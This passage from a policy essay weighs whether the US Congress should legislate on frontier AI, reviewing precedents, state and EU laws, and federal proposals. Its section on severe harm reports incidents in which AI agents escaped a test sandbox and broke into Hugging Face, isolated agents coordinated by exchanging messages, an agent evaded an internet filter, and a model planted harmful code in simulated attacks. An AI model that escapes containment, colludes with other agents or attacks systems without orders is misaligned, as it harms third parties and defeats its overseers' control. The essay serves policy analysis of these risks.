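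The case for this approach rested mostly on the internet's rapid growth and the fear of stopping it. Supporters such as Adam Thierer credit the approach with America's lead in the industry. A small website could not have checked every message its users wrote, and might have banned posting if it could be sued over each one. Critics reply that a rule meant for small online forums now protects some of the world's richest companies. It also gives them less reason to deal with harassment or fraud, because the victims usually can't make them pay. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for an online privacy law, but twenty years later Congress still had not passed a general one. By then, companies had built huge businesses on personal data and had good reason to oppose such a law.

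Both sides have a point, and it is hard to judge between them from the record. America also had large public research programs, plenty of venture capital and a huge domestic market. The European Union gave websites some protection from lawsuits in 2000 and produced far fewer giant companies, so legal protection alone probably doesn't explain American success. The clearest lesson is about timing. Light rules made sense when websites were small and little was known, but nobody had arranged for Congress to reconsider them once the websites had grown.

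### What five cases can establish

These cases can't show how often mixed policies succeed. Even if four of the five had clearly worked and all had been picked at random, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent. They were not picked at random. All are famous and American, and NIH was central to two. A technology that regulation stopped early would have left much less history to study. Whether the policies succeeded is also uncertain, since nobody knows what would have happened to DNA research without guidelines or to nuclear power under a stricter AEC.

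The cases are more useful for showing how a policy reaches people, and whom it misses.

| Policy | Who had to comply | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| NIH's 1976 DNA guidelines | Scientists with federal grants | Companies using their own money |
| The 2026 ban on funding gain-of-function research | Federally funded projects | Laboratories without federal money |
| NASA's safety threshold | Companies carrying its astronauts | Companies selling only tourist flights |
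| NSF's limits on commercial traffic | Users of its main network | Private networks |
| Nuclear licensing from 1954 | Every commercial reactor | The government's own weapons reactors |

Only the last policy rested on a statute requiring a licence, and only it covered private companies even if they wanted nothing else from the government.

### Leverage over frontier AI companies

University biologists in 1976 had few sources of funding besides federal grants, whereas frontier AI companies have enough money to turn grants down. If the government offered one of these companies a $100 million grant on condition that it delay a model expected to earn $1 billion a month, the company would refuse any delay longer than about three days.

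Conditions on public computing would mainly reach universities and small firms, because the largest companies have their own data centers. The conditions could still be useful, for example by requiring researchers to report dangerous results. They would matter more if the largest companies someday needed government data or scarce government-owned computing.

Procurement is more promising, because agencies are also customers. A company that made $300 million a year in profit from federal contracts would accept an independent safety test that cost $50 million, but not a rule that cost it $2 billion in commercial sales. To protect the public as well, the agency would have to test the model that everyone else uses, because it might learn little about that model from testing a special government version. NASA had more power than most agencies would have over AI because it was a major customer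 for crewed flights to orbit and could wait for a safe design. An agency that badly wants the newest model, perhaps for military use, may waive its own conditions, which brings back the dual-mandate problem.

The American testing center already has a version of that problem, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Separating testing from promotion would help, but recent events at the NRC suggest that a separate agency stays independent only as long as presidents and Congress let it.

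Permits give officials another kind of leverage. AI companies need land and electricity for their data centers, and some are turning to new nuclear reactors. Officials could require a company that wants a permit to protect its models from theft or report serious incidents. But a court might reject a condition that had little to do with the building, and the company could move to a state or country with looser requirements. Officials also have the most influence before construction starts. Once the data center is running, the company can use it to train models nobody had imagined when it applied for the permit.

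A permit to sell the product would be much harder to avoid. *Germ-Line Editing and Congressional Reaction* (2017) describes a measure that blocked medical treatments that change genes children would inherit. The measure, which President Obama signed in December 2015, forbade the Food and Drug Administration to spend money reviewing applications for such treatments. Because nobody may legally test one on patients without that review, the measure stopped private clinics as well as publicly funded ones. Congress could do this through a budget only because a statute already required the FDA's permission. Frontier AI models have no such requirement, so a rule that reached every developer would need a new law.

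## Does frontier AI need legislation now? The argument premise by premise

Only a statute can reach every frontier developer, but it doesn't follow that Congress should pass one, or pass it soon. The case for legislating in the Congress that begins in January 2027 depends on five premises:

1. Severe harm is possible within the time it takes to pass a law.
2. Developers do not bear the full cost of that harm, and voluntary measures are not enough to prevent it.
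3. Existing law leaves gaps.
4. Waiting makes effective action harder.
5. A law drafted now would do more good than harm.

The first three premises are reasons to have a law eventually, the fourth is the reason to hurry, and the fifth is about whether legislators can write a good one. The premises support each other, since rapid progress is evidence for both the first and the fourth. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each should therefore be more than 33 percent sure that all five are true, which is the figure if they were independent. A law can also be worthwhile even if nobody is sure of the premises, and how sure someone needs to be depends on the law. On the earlier figures, the chance of disaster needed to justify a ban on frontier models is 50 times the chance needed to justify a reporting duty.

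### Could severe harm come first?

California took about a year to pass its frontier AI law, SB 53, and bring it into force. The European Union took more than five years to go from proposing its AI Act to enforcing it against developers of general-purpose models. The first premise is therefore about what could happen within roughly one to five years.

The best evidence for it is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, the agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape the sealed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then used an exposed coding environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal as a base. From there they got into Hugging Face through two weaknesses, searched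 for credentials and tried new routes when the old ones failed. They took about 17,600 actions over several days.

OpenAI had not told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models that resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning methods their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, later investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

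Other intrusions followed or came to light. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. The same month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Britain's AI Security Institute then tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some of its safeguards switched off. In 29 percent of simulated runs, the model planted harmful code in software that others would install, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were off limits. The rate for an earlier OpenAI model was 6 percent, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

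Nobody died in any of these incidents, and the damage at Hugging Face was small. Shivam reports that the only customer content the agents reached was a set of test answers in five datasets. But the incidents show that frontier agents sometimes attack real organizations without orders, and that a developer may not notice in time. Given that, a serious attack on a hospital or a bank is easy to imagine, but an engineered epidemic is much harder to imagine because an agent would need skills, materials and helpers that none of these cases involved.

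How much worse things could get in a few years depends partly on whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic, where it had access to scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration comes from its researchers' use of AI. If that pace continued through the two years of the next Congress, a law passed at the end would come after as much progress as four years brought at the earlier rate.

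The factor of two is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Employees who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the company is moving only twice as fast, either these employees overestimate their gains or much of the company's speed depends on work that AI doesn't yet help with.

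Evidence from elsewhere suggests that AI gives real but uneven help with research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' estimated success on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing some of the code that runs finished models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier test in which six models each had up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made that training very fast, and the best model improved its speed by about 1.5 percent. By METR's very rough estimate, spending the same amount on human work would have improved it by about 4 percent. But the models in that test were older than the ones behind the acceleration at Anthropic.

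METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. It adds that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Forecasts differ by decades. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expect artificial general intelligence around 2050, if it comes this century. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since the institute asked about systems that outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even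 the slower forecast implies roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, or nearly 2 percent a year if spread evenly, so it doesn't rule out an early arrival.

These dates matter less to the first premise than both camps tend to assume, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were nowhere near meeting the institute's definition of general intelligence. The premise is well supported for large-scale computer attacks, but it depends on judgment for the deaths of millions, and that affects which laws the premise can justify.

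### Do companies restrain themselves?

A developer worth $1 trillion cannot pay for a $10 trillion accident, so the first half of the second premise is hard to dispute. The second half is more contested, because the companies did hold back in 2026.

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until August 28. In September, after an agent got around a filter meant to limit its internet access, the company said it would pause most other work that let its most capable models use tools. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training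 environments for several weeks. These steps must have been expensive, and no American law required them.

They were also faster than Congress. OpenAI stopped training within weeks of the July attack, while Congress had still not agreed on a law by early December. Someone who trusts the companies can add that they have commercial reasons to be careful. A model that hacks strangers is bad publicity, especially for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in November.

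But each company decided when to pause, for how long and what would count as safe enough to resume. Most of the pauses also came after something had already gone wrong. A promise to stop beforehand would be more useful, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had already found in 2025 that the company released a model at one risk level without fully defining the next, despite promising in 2023 to define it first. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did set thresholds for the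 next level.

Anthropic's exception for close competitors is understandable. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to those that continue, and the public may be no safer. Han and colleagues modeled this kind of race. It is a reason for a rule that binds every company at once, and some of the competing companies agree. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, and it wants the law to require companies to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Large companies can survive rules that might put smaller ones out of business, which is a reason to read OpenAI's proposals carefully. But a reporting duty that applies only to the biggest developers is unlikely to hurt small competitors.

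Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to solve the problem without a law. In a September 12 essay, he urged the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Yet METR found that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as a year before. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. Most of that speedup happened before Amodei's essay, so it does not show that he was insincere, but it does show how much acceleration a voluntary slowdown would have to offset.

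The White House accord that six companies signed on September 29 has a similar weakness. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. President Trump described it as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). AP reports that it could at least lead to later regulation.

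When disclosure is voluntary, the company also decides what to withhold. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. He may well be right, but a statute could require companies to show such evidence to officials in confidence, which would keep it from rivals without leaving the decision to the company. The second premise therefore still holds after the pauses of 2026, which show that companies will sometimes restrain themselves on their own terms.

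### What existing law misses

Existing laws apply to companies that build AI, so opponents of a federal statute can fairly ask what gap it would fill. Victims can sue these companies, and using AI to steal or kill is already a crime. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). California has a frontier AI law, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. American companies that sell their models in Europe must also comply with the EU's AI Act.

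The main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers intentionally. If no one at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face, a prosecutor would probably struggle to convict anybody. Hugging Face could sue, but the damages might be modest because the intrusion mostly exposed test answers. A lawsuit would also do nothing about the many near misses that injure nobody, even though people can learn the most from them.

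No federal statute requires frontier developers to report such near misses or lets officials halt a dangerous release. When the White House intervened in the release of Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, it had to improvise. The government's testing center works with companies by agreement, so it cannot require them to share a model.

Congress can fill part of the information gap without a new law. Its committees can call company staff to testify under oath. Wiblin wants to know which models each company is training, how much computing power it is using, and whether any company has run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. Hearings could produce answers within months, and a president cannot veto a subpoena. But members have to know what to ask, and the answers go out of date as soon as a company starts training its next model.

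State laws are a more serious objection to the third premise. Most of the leading developers are based in California, so that state could in principle regulate them. Wiblin wants California to act as a stopgap until Congress acts, because he thinks companies may be able to fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. States may also move faster than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues. A state can order a company to publish a safety plan or report an accident, but it has no intelligence agency to monitor foreign spies or terrorists, and it cannot control exports or negotiate with Beijing. The lack of federal law therefore still leaves a gap, though for disclosure and incident reporting the gap is smaller than it was two years ago.

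Existing law may be an obstacle, because rival companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from colluding. *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) suggested a narrow exemption for cooperation on safety and security. That minor technical idea looks more important now that Amodei has proposed that the industry coordinate its pace. Only Congress can grant a firm exemption from antitrust law.

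### Two clocks and a veto

The usual argument for the fourth premise is that AI improves much faster than legislatures work. METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

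That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. METR's confidence interval for the later model runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be from about 3.5 to 5.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports a more recent figure of about four months.

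If horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 64-fold in two years. At seven months they would grow about 11-fold. A model that can do 12 hours of work would become one that can do about 19 working weeks on the faster trend, or a little over three on the slower one. Compare that with the time it takes to make law:

| Process | Months | Doublings, if one takes 4 months | Doublings, if one takes 7 months |
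|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from introduction to effect | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| One US Congress | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | 63 | 16 | 9 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the first postponed high-risk duties | 79 | 20 | 11 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the last postponed high-risk duties | 87 | 22 | 12 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so negotiators added them later. Enforcement of those rules began in August 2026. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

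The comparison proves less than it seems to. No one knows whether the trend will hold, and METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The tasks are also tidy, with clear answers, and as Lee points out, much real work isn't like that. More importantly, a longer horizon doesn't make every law obsolete. A duty to report break-ins works the same way whether the agent that broke in could work for 12 hours or for 12 weeks. Rapid progress is a problem mainly for laws that list particular abilities or technical thresholds. But it also means that each year of delay exposes people to more capable models without whatever protection the law would have given them.

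A better objection to the fourth premise is that waiting might make a strong law easier to pass. Public opinion has been moving toward regulation. Wiblin cites results close to those of the AP-NORC poll, in which 67 percent of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and only 2 percent say too slowly. He also reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

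That last number needs care because it combines AI with data centers. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state ballot measures to restrict data centers, which people oppose for reasons unrelated to rogue agents, such as electricity bills. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes the Alliance for Secure AI's finding that 81 percent of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety, but that finding comes from the advocacy group's own poll, and few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety. Even Wiblin, who wants strong regulation, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the issues that moved voters. Still, no poll here suggests that the public wants less regulation.

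Turning that mood into law is difficult. In the Senate, a minority can block most bills with a filibuster unless 60 of 100 senators vote to end debate. Democrats will have 56 seats in January, so they will need at least four Republicans. In September, the Senate blocked a shutdown bill by John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. The 60-vote rule also makes it harder to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters of a moratorium couldn't find even 50 votes in 2025, and Transformer's *A deal not worth making* expected later attempts to need 60.

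Trump could then veto the bill. He said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. With 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a bill mild enough to attract them might not be much use.

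He sees several ways around a veto. Some measures, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft, might be so popular that the president would not bother to fight them. Congress can add others to bills that the president can hardly refuse, like the annual defense budget. The Senate can also hold up nominees for jobs that deal with AI. These routes could produce incident reports, whistleblower protection and a bigger budget for the testing center, but probably not a licensing system. There are already signs of cooperation. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, which two Democrats and a Republican will lead.

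The fourth premise is therefore true of the technology but doubtful as a claim about politics. Models will be more capable in 2029, when Trump leaves office, but by then the president could be someone who wants to regulate them. Legislators who wait for that are betting either that nothing terrible will happen first or that something bad enough will happen to persuade their colleagues.

### Would a law written now do more good than harm?

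Many people who worry about AI still distrust what Congress would do about it, and American regulation has a mixed record. Luke Muehlhauser, for example, thinks that the United States generally regulates too much and that most people underrate rapid innovation. But he makes an exception for AI, because about half the experts on it see a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. While working at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and serving on Anthropic's board, he published a list of twelve policies he thought were likely to help, including licences for frontier models, independent testing, incident reports and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly.

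His argument shifts the burden of proof for one technology only. It depends on expert opinion, and experts can share a mistake. The economist Tyler Cowen complained that the policies rested on fears that had "never even been modeled". Economists, including Jones, have modeled them since, but they had to make up the probabilities. Cowen could accept some of the ideas if officials applied them permissively, much as they approve each new iPhone. He also asked why the government's subsidies for AI should escape criticism. Muehlhauser had mentioned the subsidies in a note, where he leaned weakly toward thinking that public money for AI research did more harm than good.

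He wrote in 2023 that none of the twelve items on his list had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do net harm. Legislators can now learn from California's and Europe's laws and from several bills in Congress, though the disagreements over those bills suggest that the details are still far from settled.

The argument over kill switches shows how a law might fail to achieve its purpose. Several bills would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. Giella reports that Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring, since AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown. Gates told NBC that the debate "just sort of shows how nontechnical various people are". The Hugging Face attack largely supports his view. It took place from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI didn't work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably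 responsible. A switch would have been useless for that week because OpenAI didn't know it needed to use one. A law that required both a switch and good monitoring would make more sense than one that required only the switch, which might leave legislators thinking they had solved the problem.

Trump and his allies most often object that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will catch up, and the world will get dangerous AI anyway from a government that Americans trust less. This is a powerful objection to a domestic ban on frontier models, because a ban would give up the American lead and do nothing to prevent accidents with Chinese models.

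It is much weaker against milder rules. Suppose that American companies are eight months ahead and that a new safety test takes three months. If they can train their next models while they wait, each release comes three months late, and the lead falls to five months and stays there. But if a law stopped all training for three months of every year, the delays would accumulate and erase the lead in less than three years. A duty to report incidents would not reduce the lead.

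Some rules would even protect America's lead. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that China is stealing the weights of American models, in which case faster progress by an American company would also give China better models sooner. A law requiring better security would slow American companies a little and perhaps slow China a lot. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the chip model in question. An administration that approves such sales has a hard time arguing that a few safety reports would make America lose the race.

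China might also be willing to slow down. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Muehlhauser expected the path to global rules to start with one country adopting an effective policy and then persuading others, as the United States did with its 2022 chip export controls, though this is more a hope than a forecast. The China objection is still a good reason to prefer rules that cause little delay, but it is a poor argument against having any rules.

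The last argument for acting early is that the alternative is a law written in a panic. Wiblin expects that after a serious AI disaster the public would be furious, and legislators who had never followed the subject would have to vote on it. Hurting AI companies might become a goal in itself, and politicians would need a message short enough to fit on a sign, which he guesses would be "ban superintelligence". Senator Bernie Sanders has already proposed a permanent ban, and AP reports that a group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign to halt all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

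An emergency can also lead legislators to blame the wrong cause. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, and many people worried about cyberattacks and AI. Giella reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said investigators had found no cyberattack or coordinated operation by a foreign state. If he is right, and Congress had rushed out an AI law that week, it would have been responding to outages that AI did not cause.

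But this argument supports preparing a law more than passing one. Committee staff could write a careful bill in 2027, hold hearings on it and keep it ready, and much of what Wiblin recommends is that kind of drafting. Passing a law early wouldn't stop an angry Congress from passing a harsher one later, but it could make the later law better informed. Unlike a bill kept ready, a law in force from 2027 could require companies to report their near misses, so after a disaster in 2029 officials would have two years of reports and a staff that knows how to read them.

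## Laws that can be changed as evidence arrives

A duty to report near misses would be useful even if Congress later rewrote the rest of the law. Legislators have several other ways to act early without settling every detail, and each can go wrong.

### Ways to act early

Reporting duties commit a government to very little. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that a rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Reporting fails if the law defines an incident too narrowly, as the EU's AI Act does, or if nobody qualified reads the reports.

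A legislature can also set a goal in a statute and let an agency write and update the details. Winter and Bullock show why this can help with the example of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have taken a new statute, whereas an agency could have updated its own rule much faster. But voters can't remove agency officials, who may side with the industry, and recent Supreme Court decisions limit how much power Congress can delegate.

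A trigger brings a duty into force only when a stated event occurs or a model reaches a stated ability. For example, a law could require stronger protection against theft once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers would not have to pay for that protection before then. But a developer whose duties begin at a test score of 50 percent has a reason to aim for 49. And if the test catches only seven in ten dangerous models, the duty won't apply to the other three.

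A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This removes useless rules without a repeal vote, but it can remove useful ones just as easily. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a law that lapses under a divided government may not be replaced for years. Legislatures can also renew a law out of habit, as Congress did with the ban on safety rules for space passengers.

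An emergency order lets an official stop a dangerous activity at once and justify the decision more fully later. The official may be wrong, or may use the power to punish a company. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because of these risks. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to abuse wartime powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

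All these devices depend on capacity building, which means hiring experts, setting up secure systems and practicing tests before anyone knows which rules the government will need. This is also the easiest part to neglect, because a lack of staff causes no trouble until there is an emergency. Good staff are also hard to keep, since AI companies can pay many times a government salary.

### Radical optionality

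Winter and Bullock build a whole strategy around capacity. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend heavily on being able to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

- Within ten years, AI may change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what good or harm will follow, or how best to govern it.
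- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the ability to oversee it takes years, so governments can't wait until it exists.

The web version of *Radical Optionality* adds that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. Many people who want strict rules would reject that assumption, but most of the proposals don't depend on it, because pessimists also have reason to want officials to know what companies are building.

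Winter and Bullock would have companies publish safety information that isn't sensitive and send the rest to a federal agency in confidence. Independent auditors would check whether each company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it. Employees could report serious dangers without punishment, even if nobody had broken a law. California's SB 53 already gives special protection to some employees, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks.

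The government would also test models, pay for more independent testers and share results with close allies. It would clarify that companies may exchange certain safety information without breaking antitrust law. It would write voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft, then make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the Pentagon does with cybersecurity. It could keep a reserve corps of experts from industry to call on in an emergency. Where rules were needed, they would leave room for change, for example by requiring a company to reduce a risk but letting it choose how.

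The "radical" part is how much Winter and Bullock want governments to spend on these preparations: "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital." They argue that, with stakes this high, even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the spending. But they reject similar reasoning from supporters of precaution, who say that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI's potential benefits may also be infinite. By the same logic, a 5 percent chance that a program will help isn't enough if it is equally likely to do comparable harm. A shortage of experts also limits what money can buy. Their argument justifies a much larger budget than today's, but not an almost unlimited one.

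People who want strict rules now can object that nothing on the list stops a dangerous release, even an irreversible one such as publishing a model's weights. Winter and Bullock reply that strict rules in democracies might not reduce the risk, since authoritarian states would continue their research, and that governments are bad at predicting technology. The personal computer, for instance, soon made Congress's 1992 law on home audio taping mostly obsolete. They also say that people who want a pause can support these measures and keep campaigning for one. This is good advice unless Congress passes a mild law and concludes that it has dealt with the problem.

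People who want no new rules, such as Thierer, raise the opposite objection. An agency with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and small duties can grow. Lawfare carries a similar warning that early rules can favor the companies best able to comply, discourage disruptive inventions and have irreversible effects. Winter and Bullock concede that officials could misuse their powers, and they rely on elected politicians to supervise those officials. They add that nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important in war, the government will intervene anyway, and it will probably do so badly if it is unprepared. Private certification, which Ball prefers, also requires preparation, because a competent public office still has to oversee the certifiers.

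### Laws with automatic branches

Winter and Bullock would leave most later choices to better-informed officials. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, published in the digest of Harvard's law and technology journal, Skladany proposes that legislators make many of those choices now. A statute would work like a decision tree. If AI destroyed jobs, one branch would pay extra unemployment benefits and raise taxes on the rich. If AI created jobs, another would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. The statute could also use sliding scales, such as taxes on the wealthy that rose as incomes became more unequal.

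Skladany would regulate models in the same way. As models improved, the law could limit who may use them for medical research, or stop developers from training them on a growing range of human psychological weaknesses. Several AI companies have already promised to add particular safeguards once a model has particular abilities. Skladany considers these promises insufficient because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties and leave the public out of the decision. A statute would also let companies know in advance what they would have to do for their next model.

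Choosing what to measure is difficult. American unemployment rose to nearly 15 percent in April 2020 because of Covid, so a branch tied to job losses would have taken effect even though AI hadn't caused them. Legislators also can't write a branch for a danger they haven't imagined. In 1908 they could have written one for car crashes, but not for smog. Skladany notes that legislators could amend the branches, but amending them brings back the delay the automatic law was supposed to avoid. His idea works best for a familiar danger with a reliable measure, such as the number of break-ins by AI systems.

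### What is already law

The main laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to disclose information and manage their own risks.

| Law | Who is covered | What it requires | Who enforces it | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety plan, a report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, protection for some whistleblowers | The state attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
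| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A published safety plan and incident reports within 72 hours | The state attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | January 2027 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | All developers that sell such models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models, usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Technical documents and a copyright policy; for the most capable models, also risk assessment, incident reports and security | The European AI Office, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

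Illinois has a closely related statute, SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote a federal bill on the same subject. In 2026, California followed SB 53 with laws on outside auditing.

Winter and Bullock point out that the state laws essentially require companies to produce documents they were already publishing voluntarily. The laws are therefore easy to follow, and they stop a company from abandoning its safety plan when a rival catches up, but a company can still write a weak plan. The EU asks for more detail, some of which companies give to the regulator in confidence. Its regulators can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which officials in California and New York can't do under these laws.

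The text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. As California passed it, the law requires a developer to report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so the developer probably wouldn't have had to report it on that ground.

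California's law requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature has to make any change. The EU delegates more, letting its officials adjust the threshold for the most capable models. They can't, however, change the decision to regulate models instead of companies. Winter and Bullock report that regulating models has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one.

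### Federal proposals, from mild to severe

The mildest federal proposal would restrict states more than companies. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI safety and discrimination rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). The request is based on the assumption that those rules do more harm than good. Overriding them would not by itself give the federal government any expertise, and only a later Congress could reverse the override.

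The other proposals would let federal officials stop a model, and the table lists them roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Proposal | When officials could stop a model | What it assumes people can know | Who supplies the expertise | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After it causes certain catastrophes | Which system caused the harm | Developers and the Homeland Security Department | Developers restart the system |
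| Anthropic's draft bill | If a judge agrees that it poses a near-term risk of mass harm | That the harm is coming, well enough to convince a judge | Outside evaluators and the Commerce Department | The judge lifts the order |
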